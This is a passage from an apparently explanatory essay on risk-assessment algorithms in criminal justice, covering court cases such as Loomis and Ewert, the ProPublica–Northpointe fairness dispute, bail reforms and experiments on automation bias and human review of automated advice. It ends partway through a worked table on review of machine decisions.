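Wisconsin's highest court faced a harder case in 2016, because nobody in the courtroom knew how the defendant's risk score worked. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high-risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also stated that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

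The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the risk scores in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

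Loomis made three arguments that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The court rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016).

Loomis first objected that he could not check the accuracy of the score. The developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Bradley replied that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could correct the answers and argue that other evidence showed the score to be wrong. Loomis could therefore have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he had no way of finding out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight.

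His second objection was that a score based on groups could not produce an individualized sentence. Bradley partly agreed, noting that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. She concluded that letting a score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, but that a judge who weighed the score with other facts would have more information.

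Finally, Loomis objected to COMPAS's use of his sex, and the two sides disagreed about how the tool used it. Bradley accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes. She acknowledged that this argument from accuracy had limits, since Loomis had not claimed a breach of the constitutional right to equal protection.

The evidence of accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. Researchers advising California's prison system in 2007 found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A later Californian study found its general scale acceptable but its violence scale below the conventional standard. Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population. Shirley Abrahamson, a concurring judge, complained that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The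 court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer had said that he did not design it for sentencing.

### Can a warning do the work?

The court's remedy was to let judges see the score along with a written account of its defects. A presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

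- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weights factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it.
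- Its developer meant it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

These warnings show that the court did not regard COMPAS as neutral. Defence lawyers can cite them in argument, and the court wanted the list revised as evidence changed. But most of the warnings are hard for a judge to apply to an individual defendant's score. The clearest example is the third, which gives no estimate of how large any racial error might be. A judge who lowered the scores of Black defendants to correct for it would be taking race into account, which Wisconsin law forbids at sentencing, so the judge can only trust the score a little less for every defendant.

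The court's distinction between permitted and forbidden uses of the score is also hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison, but may use it to help assess whether that person could be supervised safely in the community. For a defendant on the border between prison and probation, these are nearly the same question. The distinction matters most when a judge is deciding whether to rule out probation, and the trial judge had mentioned the score while doing so.

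The trial judge had not seen most of the warnings when he passed sentence, so his decision does not show whether they work. He said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and he also said that the score had "reinforced" his view. If it made him more confident in that view, it could have affected the sentence even though he had other reasons.

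The two concurring opinions tried to set firmer rules. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that depends on the judge's state of mind and leaves little trace in the record. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance each time they considered it, which an appeals court could at least check. Neither proposal would have required disclosure of the formula. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process.

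Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court invited the federal government's views in March 2017 and declined the case that June (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). California Courts, the state judiciary's administrative body, has cited the Indiana and Wisconsin rulings together as approving the use of risk scores at sentencing, within limits.

### Ewert: the agency has to test its tools

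In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada placed the burden of checking risk tools on the government instead of on the person reading the scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending and his psychopathy. He argued that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous people. The court based its decision on a statute that requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is accurate.

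The service argued in effect that this duty covered facts in a file but not test results. A majority disagreed. The service had known for years of doubts about whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and had kept using them without finding out. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's own summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

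Ewert won because the service had failed to investigate whether its tools were biased, and a prisoner could hardly have done that research himself. He did not prove bias, and the majority rejected his constitutional claims and did not ban the tools. Requiring the service to investigate is better suited to errors that no single file reveals, like those in the invented North and South districts. Wisconsin's court had noticed a similar gap in the evidence, the missing validation study, and responded by telling judges about it. The courts differed partly because Loomis had no comparable statute to rely on.

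### ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about fairness

Testing a tool across groups does not always settle whether it is fair. Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters checked who faced new charges within two years, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of new charges.

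Among people who did not reoffend by this measure, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk. Its mistakes tended to harm Black defendants and favour white ones. Bradley reported this conclusion in *Loomis*, without the figures, and noted that Northpointe disputed it.

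Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had asked the wrong question. It argued that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the relevant measure is how often people with a given label go on to reoffend. Among defendants COMPAS labelled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so by this measure the label was about equally accurate for both groups.

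ProPublica tested error rate balance, while Northpointe tested predictive parity. Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high-risk and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of the high-risk label that proves correct | 60% | 60% |
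| Share of reoffenders whom the score misses | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The score is equally trustworthy in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but a person in Group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then:

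share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For Group A, this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. For Group B, the first term is only 0.25, so the result is 10%. Whenever *p* differs between groups and the score is imperfect, at least one of the other quantities must also differ. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges.

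A developer could equalise the false alarms by setting a higher threshold for Group A, but a high-risk label would then mean something different in each group, and some people in Group A would go free with scores that would keep people in Group B in jail. Which error matters more depends on what the label is for. False alarms are very serious if the label sends people to prison, but may matter less if it only offers them treatment. The 51% and 39% are rates of recorded charges, which partly reflect where police look.

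ProPublica used thousands of scores and outcomes to measure how often the tool was wrong, and did not need Northpointe's formula, which was a trade secret. Seeing the formula would have helped Loomis question its weights, but he still would not have known how often the tool was wrong about people like him. No defendant can collect the data needed to find that out, though a state that uses the tool on everyone already has most of it.

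### How much an algorithm could improve bail

The strongest argument for scores is that judges acting alone make worse mistakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) tested this using about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm mainly to predict missed hearings. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race.

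Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar cases, so the researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm then chose which of these defendants to jail until its detention rate matched that of stricter judges. Its additional detentions led to better results than the stricter judges' did.

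In the main simulation, following the algorithm could have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more missed hearings. It could have done this while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

These large gains are a good reason to take scores seriously, but not to think them neutral. Judges may care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or a home, so some of their apparent mistakes may be deliberate choices. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the algorithm's recommendations, whereas in practice a judge reads the score and then decides.

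### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

Kentucky provides the best evidence of what happens then. Its bail law, *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011), required courts to release low-risk defendants on their own promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which involves no upfront payment. The same terms applied to moderate-risk defendants, but courts also had to consider conditions such as electronic monitoring or drug tests.

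An earlier version of Section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes referred to low and moderate risk, which are also the tool's categories, but did not mention a score. The state's general definitions describe a pretrial risk assessment as an objective, research-based and validated tool. "Objective" there most plausibly means that the result comes from a fixed procedure and not from the judge's impression. A later version of the section adds that a court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment", but the judge still decides whether a defendant poses a low risk and can disagree with the tool.

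Preston (2011), explaining the law to fellow public defenders, expected it to reduce detention significantly if courts applied it as written. He also foresaw courts "bending the new laws to fit their current practices" and advised early and frequent appeals.

His warning proved accurate. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions in more than a million Kentucky criminal cases before and after the law took effect. The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet, "Judges were going back to their prior ways."

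The overall release rate rose much less than 13 points even at first, probably because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it. Missed hearings and new arrests increased somewhat, and Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Kentucky therefore got neither the gains of the New York simulation nor the surge in racial disparity that critics had predicted.

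Judges' habits may not be the only explanation. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used that leeway. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail despite the tool, with large differences between counties.

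In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright compared Black and white defendants with the same risk level and similar charges. Among moderate-risk defendants, judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release without money bail when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more after the law, which added to the racial gap. The pattern of overrides is consistent with selective adherence, the tendency to follow automated advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. But court records cannot show what the judges believed, and some judges may have known facts about the defendants that Albright's data lacked.

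These studies complicate the idea that people stop checking a tool with a reputation for objectivity. Kentucky law described the tool as objective, but judges often overrode it. This was full human review, and in Albright's data the overrides widened racial differences. A legislature that saw only this evidence might reasonably want to restrict overrides, as Louisiana later did for parole, although judges' errors would not make the score more accurate.

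Kentucky's courts removed the judge from some release decisions. According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, a programme there scores defendants from 2 to 12 and releases those who score 7 or less before they appear in court. To qualify, they must face only non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges or lesser violations, and no exclusion can apply. A higher score leads only to a hearing.

### Support falls away in 2020

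California went further than Kentucky in August 2018, when Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished money bail. Local staff would have assessed most people arrested for felonies, released those at low risk, held those at high risk for a judge, and applied local rules to those in between. The bill required scientific research to show that a tool was accurate and reliable, and also required tools to minimise bias. The second requirement suggests that legislators did not assume a validated score was neutral.

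The bail industry, which the bill would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to suspend the bill until a referendum. Some civil liberties groups also opposed it, fearing that risk scores and broad judicial powers would keep more people in jail.

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk tools for years as a replacement for money bail, withdrew its support. It said that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution" because, whatever the quality of the science, they draw on data that reflect racism in policing and the courts. The institute was responding directly to a challenge to the tools' fairness, and did not claim that they predicted badly. Other reformers did not go as far as opposing the tools, and the MacArthur Foundation states that it "neither promotes nor discourages" them.

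California's voters rejected SB 10 in November 2020 by about 56% to 44%. The result is weak evidence of their views on algorithms, because the same question asked them to end money bail. Bail agents, supporters of tougher detention and critics of biased data could all have voted No. In 2026 judges still widely use pretrial tools as advice. Kentucky courts must still consider them, and a bill from the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) proposed to tie release more closely to a defendant's assessed level of risk.

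## Experiments on people who check automated advice, 1990s to 2026

Court records cannot show whether Kentucky's judges overrode their bail tool because they doubted it or out of habit. Researchers can separate such explanations by giving people the same case and changing one thing, such as whether the advice comes from a program or a person. Since the 1990s they have used this method to test both beliefs behind the laws described so far: that machines are neutral, and that a person who sees a machine's output will catch its errors.

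### Do people think machines are neutral?

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues told 230 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the first stage of its screening systematically rated women below men. Some participants read that an algorithm gave the ratings, and the rest read that a human resources specialist did. All participants then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 0 to 100.

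| Average agreement that the rater | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Acted from prejudice | 54 | 72 |

The women's ratings were equally unfair in both versions, yet participants rated the algorithm twice as objective. The "objective" score averages three statements: that the rater was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. These come close to describing mechanical objectivity, and the last is nearly true of any program. Most participants still recognised the result as discrimination, giving the algorithm 80 out of 100 on that measure.

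The researchers also expected people to be less outraged by the algorithm. The difference in their first sample of 240 was too small to rule out chance, so they recruited more than 500 more people and then found the expected effect. Adding participants after a result narrowly misses statistical significance makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers had registered the extension in advance, and the result held after a statistical correction. According to the abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, people were also less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did.

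Bigman's explanation is that people don't attribute ill will to a program. Bonezzi and Ostinelli, who also found that people see less bias in an algorithm's decisions, argue instead that people think a program treats everyone equally because it applies its rules blindly and ignores individual characteristics. Members of stigmatised groups shared this view, and it made people less willing to act against possible discrimination. The Supreme Court corrected the same mistake in *Griggs*, when it held that a rule applied equally to everyone can still discriminate.

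People trust machines more on some tasks than on others. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports click rates for online advertisements offering financial and dating advice. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. In another experiment, participants could use an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. Those who had read that share prices depend on numerical indicators relied on the forecast nearly twice as much as those who had read that feelings and intuition drive prices (0.41 against 0.22 on the researchers' measure). The laboratory studies had more than 1,400 participants, and the field studies had more than 56,000.

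The stock experiment changed the description of the task but not the algorithm. A statute that describes bail as a matter of measuring risk might have a similar effect, although nobody has shown this with judges. Castelo and colleagues also found that people consider human experts better than algorithms at choosing employees, even though software can do this.

Survey evidence shows that a belief in neutral machines can coexist with a wish for human decisions. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, an earlier version of the same research by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reanalysed a 2017 Pew survey. Pew had asked 2,090 Americans about a program that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. About 75% would not want to apply for such a job. Of the 498 who would, 42.6% said the program would be fairer or less biased. Fewer than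 2% of those who would not apply mentioned bias, so evidence that the program was unbiased might not have changed their minds.

Other results limit the claim further:

- Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let people choose who would redistribute money among them. More than 60% preferred an algorithm to a person, but not because they worried about human bias.
- In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants noticed more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, and were readier to correct decisions that they thought an algorithm had made.
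- University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Respondents who first considered human recruiters then found AI less problematic.

People tend to think a program is less prejudiced than a stranger in an office, but not less prejudiced than themselves. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) notes that the evidence on how members of protected groups respond to discriminatory algorithms still conflicts. A legislator could plausibly believe that machines are neutral, but these experiments cannot show that any particular legislator did.

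### Missed alarms and wrong instructions

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported an early test of the belief that people will catch a machine's errors. They used a flight simulator to compare people who had a computerised monitoring aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

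Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight sessions, they had to respond to 100 events, for example by pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that gave prompts about events and how to respond. It gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments were always right.

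An error of omission means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. An error of commission means following the aid's instruction although other information contradicts it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

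Skitka's totals make it possible to work out where the aid helped and where it hurt.

| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, even though students handled its failures much worse than they would have without it. Someone who cares about the average would install the aid, but someone whose case falls among the last twelve events would prefer a pilot who had never seen it. Much of the later legal dispute comes from some people focusing on average results and others on the cases where an aid fails.

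When Skitka asked the students how reliable the aid was, they estimated that it was right about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, can therefore occur without a belief that machines are infallible, and telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may not prevent it.

The setting was artificial, since the students were earning course credit, had no passengers at risk, and had ten seconds to notice a gauge. A benefits officer usually has longer and can telephone the claimant. But even in the simulator, the most obvious remedies did not fully work. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission, perhaps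 because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

### Professionals who follow discriminatory advice

For human review to serve anti-discrimination law, reviewers must notice discrimination, which is harder to spot than a gauge in its red zone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working for the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of two AI systems. The researchers had built one system to be fair, while the other was a generic system that discriminated.

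Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from the fair system or the discriminatory one. They rejected almost half the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But because they rejected both systems' advice equally often, their review did not remove the discrimination. A regulator who judged the review by how often staff overrode the system would have considered it effective.

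The design of the system made more difference than the reviewer did. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In the Commission's account of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is probably because reviewers cannot see a pattern in a single file, as in the invented districts of North and South.

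HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which American participants followed biased advice even more closely. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Without advice, or with neutral advice from a simulated AI, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, participants did too in up to 90% of cases.

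Participants who thought the advice was poor or unimportant could still be influenced by it. This repeats Skitka's finding in a setting much closer to law. It also weakens the argument that review fails because people believe machines are objective, since people without that belief sometimes failed too. Taking a test of their unconscious associations first helped participants a little, making them 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

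### Advice that agrees with a stereotype

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 550 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than if they had copied the score every time. They also judged the score's accuracy and their own poorly.

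When the score was higher than the estimate people would have made without it, it also pulled their estimates up about a quarter more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. An audit of the formula would not find this disparity, because it arises only when a person uses the score.

Green and Chen later reported that risk scores, which were supposed to inform only one part of a decision, can also change how people balance competing values. In an experiment with 2,140 participants, published in 2021, seeing a risk score made people more sensitive to risk when deciding on bail. In a second task, awarding government loans for home improvement, it made them more cautious and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

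Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested officials' use of advice in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first study, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A second study, with 904 participants, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, meaning that people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference to this tendency.

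The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud, partly using a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not run the same test on civil servants before the scandal. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of selective adherence among the public than among officials, although researchers often cite them as evidence about officials.

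A separate experiment did find a similar pattern among 124 Dutch police officers, who followed advice from a mock predictive policing system mainly when it agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the advice to them did not change this. In such cases human review fails because people check advice they dislike but not advice that confirms their prejudices.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

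Participants in laboratory experiments don't decide whether real defendants go to jail. To find out what a judge would do, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the first real-world field experiment of its kind. They randomly divided 1,891 cases into two groups of nearly equal size, and the judge received the defendant's Public Safety Assessment scores and a recommendation in only one of them.

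The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without depositing money. It came from a fixed formula that combined the scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the county was prepared to tolerate. That tolerance level was a value choice made before the judge saw any cases.

Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some evidence suggested that the judge became less harsh towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky, while racial differences barely changed.

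A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), tested whether the tool made the judge more accurate. A decision counted as accurate if the judge required cash bail from a defendant who would otherwise have misbehaved, or did not require it from one who would not have. The tool's recommendations did not improve accuracy. No defendants in the trial had their bail decided by the tool alone, but the researchers estimated that replacing the judge with it would have made the decisions worse.

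This result conflicts with the New York simulation, in which an algorithm would have done much better than judges, but the two tools were very different. The New York researchers trained a complex model on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts. A legislature that cites the New York evidence to justify a simple points system is relying on the performance of a different tool.

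*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Much of this agreement would have happened anyway. In the cases where the Dane County judge did not see the recommendation, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge chose one 54.1% of the time, not counting the cases where both favored cash bail. Measuring the tool's influence requires comparing the agreement rate with how often judges would have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation.

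### People who ignore good advice

Many people trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, although legal debate concentrates on those who trust them too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

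The cadets volunteered for an online survey with no lives at stake, and they differ from the public in more than their training, so Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training explains the gap. They also give an example of the harm aversion can do. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

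Overrides are often worse than the advice they replace. *Man and machine* discusses a study of 62 bail judges by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. In the 2023 version of their paper, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have been better at picking out relevant information it did not have, and were less likely, for example, to release people facing charges of violence against an adult. A rule against overrides would prevent many mistakes by the majority, but it would also stop these more successful judges from using what they know.

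Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that ordinary review can work. They answer a child welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate, using a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The workers were less likely to follow the system when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

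The workers did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the facts. If the formula had instead given too much weight to poverty, every score would have looked normal, and the same workers might have missed the error.

### What the pooled evidence says

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues have twice pooled experiments on people working with AI. In one of these analyses, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the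 AI alone, whichever was better.

Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found the same pattern, with a shortfall of 0.23. Combining people with AI improved the result when the people were better than the AI alone, but made it worse when the AI was better. Meehl had reported a similar tendency in counsellors who could see an equation's prediction.

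These averages do not settle what a court or benefits office should do. The experiments differ widely, and choosing the better performer after seeing the results slightly inflates that benchmark. The 2026 analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it does not cover risk scores. But the pattern has held from older systems to generative AI, which is a problem for any law that relies on a reviewer to improve the accuracy of a machine that is already more accurate than the reviewer.

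The conditions of review affect how people use automated advice, and lawmakers can influence some of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimates. More experienced professionals relied on the estimates less, but experience may also lead people to neglect accurate advice. In related work from 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change an initially correct answer.

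The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. Of these factors, law can most easily supply accountability. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions. A clerk who confirms automated refusals anonymously, and whose employer measures only speed, has an incentive to accept them without careful checking.

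It also helps if the reviewer can check the advice quickly. American courts review millions of default judgments a year, which are rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and court attorneys on an assistant that uses language models to check each case against a list of legal requirements. It cites the passage in the file that supports each recommendation. On requirements that involve a long search through documents, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, though these are the largest gains rather than typical ones. The task suited the tool because a reviewer can open the cited page to see whether a creditor filed the right document, whereas a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be checked this way.

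### Should the law still require a human reviewer?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot provide the intended protection, and that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the results. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence.

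The European hiring and lending experiment strongly supports Green because it tested working professionals on the errors that oversight policies are meant to prevent. The Allegheny study fits his argument less well. His conclusion that people "are unable to provide reliable oversight" is too broad if it includes isolated wrong scores that a caseworker can compare with other information. His claim about false security is harder to test than his claim about performance. Confirming it would require evidence that agencies adopted tools they would have rejected if the law had not provided for a human check, and none of these experiments measured that.

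Requiring proof that a tool works before anyone uses it would address errors that reviewers can't see in any single file, as Canada's Supreme Court tried to do in *Ewert*. Whether this works still depends on the standard of proof, since the North and South score would pass a test against arrest records. Green's requirement of outside review matters because someone other than the developer could ask whether arrests are the right thing to predict.

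In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq concludes that neither accuracy, a person's interest in taking part, the need for reasons nor wider social harms justify a general right to have a human decide. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a score calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to do what it predicts. Courts could enforce his proposed right, which would also address privacy, discrimination and due process.

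Where a machine predicts better than a person, the pooled experiments support Huq. Requiring a human decision in those cases would produce more errors, and the people harmed would be no better off because a person had made them. But this cannot be a general presumption, because in the Dane County trial the judge did better than the tool. Statistical calibration would not settle the dispute over COMPAS, because it does not equalise false alarm rates between groups. A defendant who wanted to enforce Huq's right would also lack the data to do so, as Loomis did.

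Some defences of human review do not depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, which no machine is. On this view, a jury is valuable partly because its members could one day stand trial. An experiment on error rates cannot refute this argument, but it can show that a particular arrangement does not provide the human judgment the argument calls for, as when a clerk confirms 500 refusals without reading them. It is unclear whether the public shares the concern. Most people in the Pew survey did not want to take part in hiring by computer, but most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm to divide their money.

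Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defended a right to contest AI decisions in 2021, and the findings support this idea more strongly than they support routine review. A person who challenges a decision can supply facts that the system never had, such as a fire that destroyed their business or a stranger with the same name. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, likewise considers human judgment essential mainly in ambiguous cases. Challenges also direct reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong, which can change how review affects accuracy.

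Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Its human reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions they see and overturn 3% of the right ones.

| | No review | Review of every decision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reviewed | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 0 | 9,500 | 700 |
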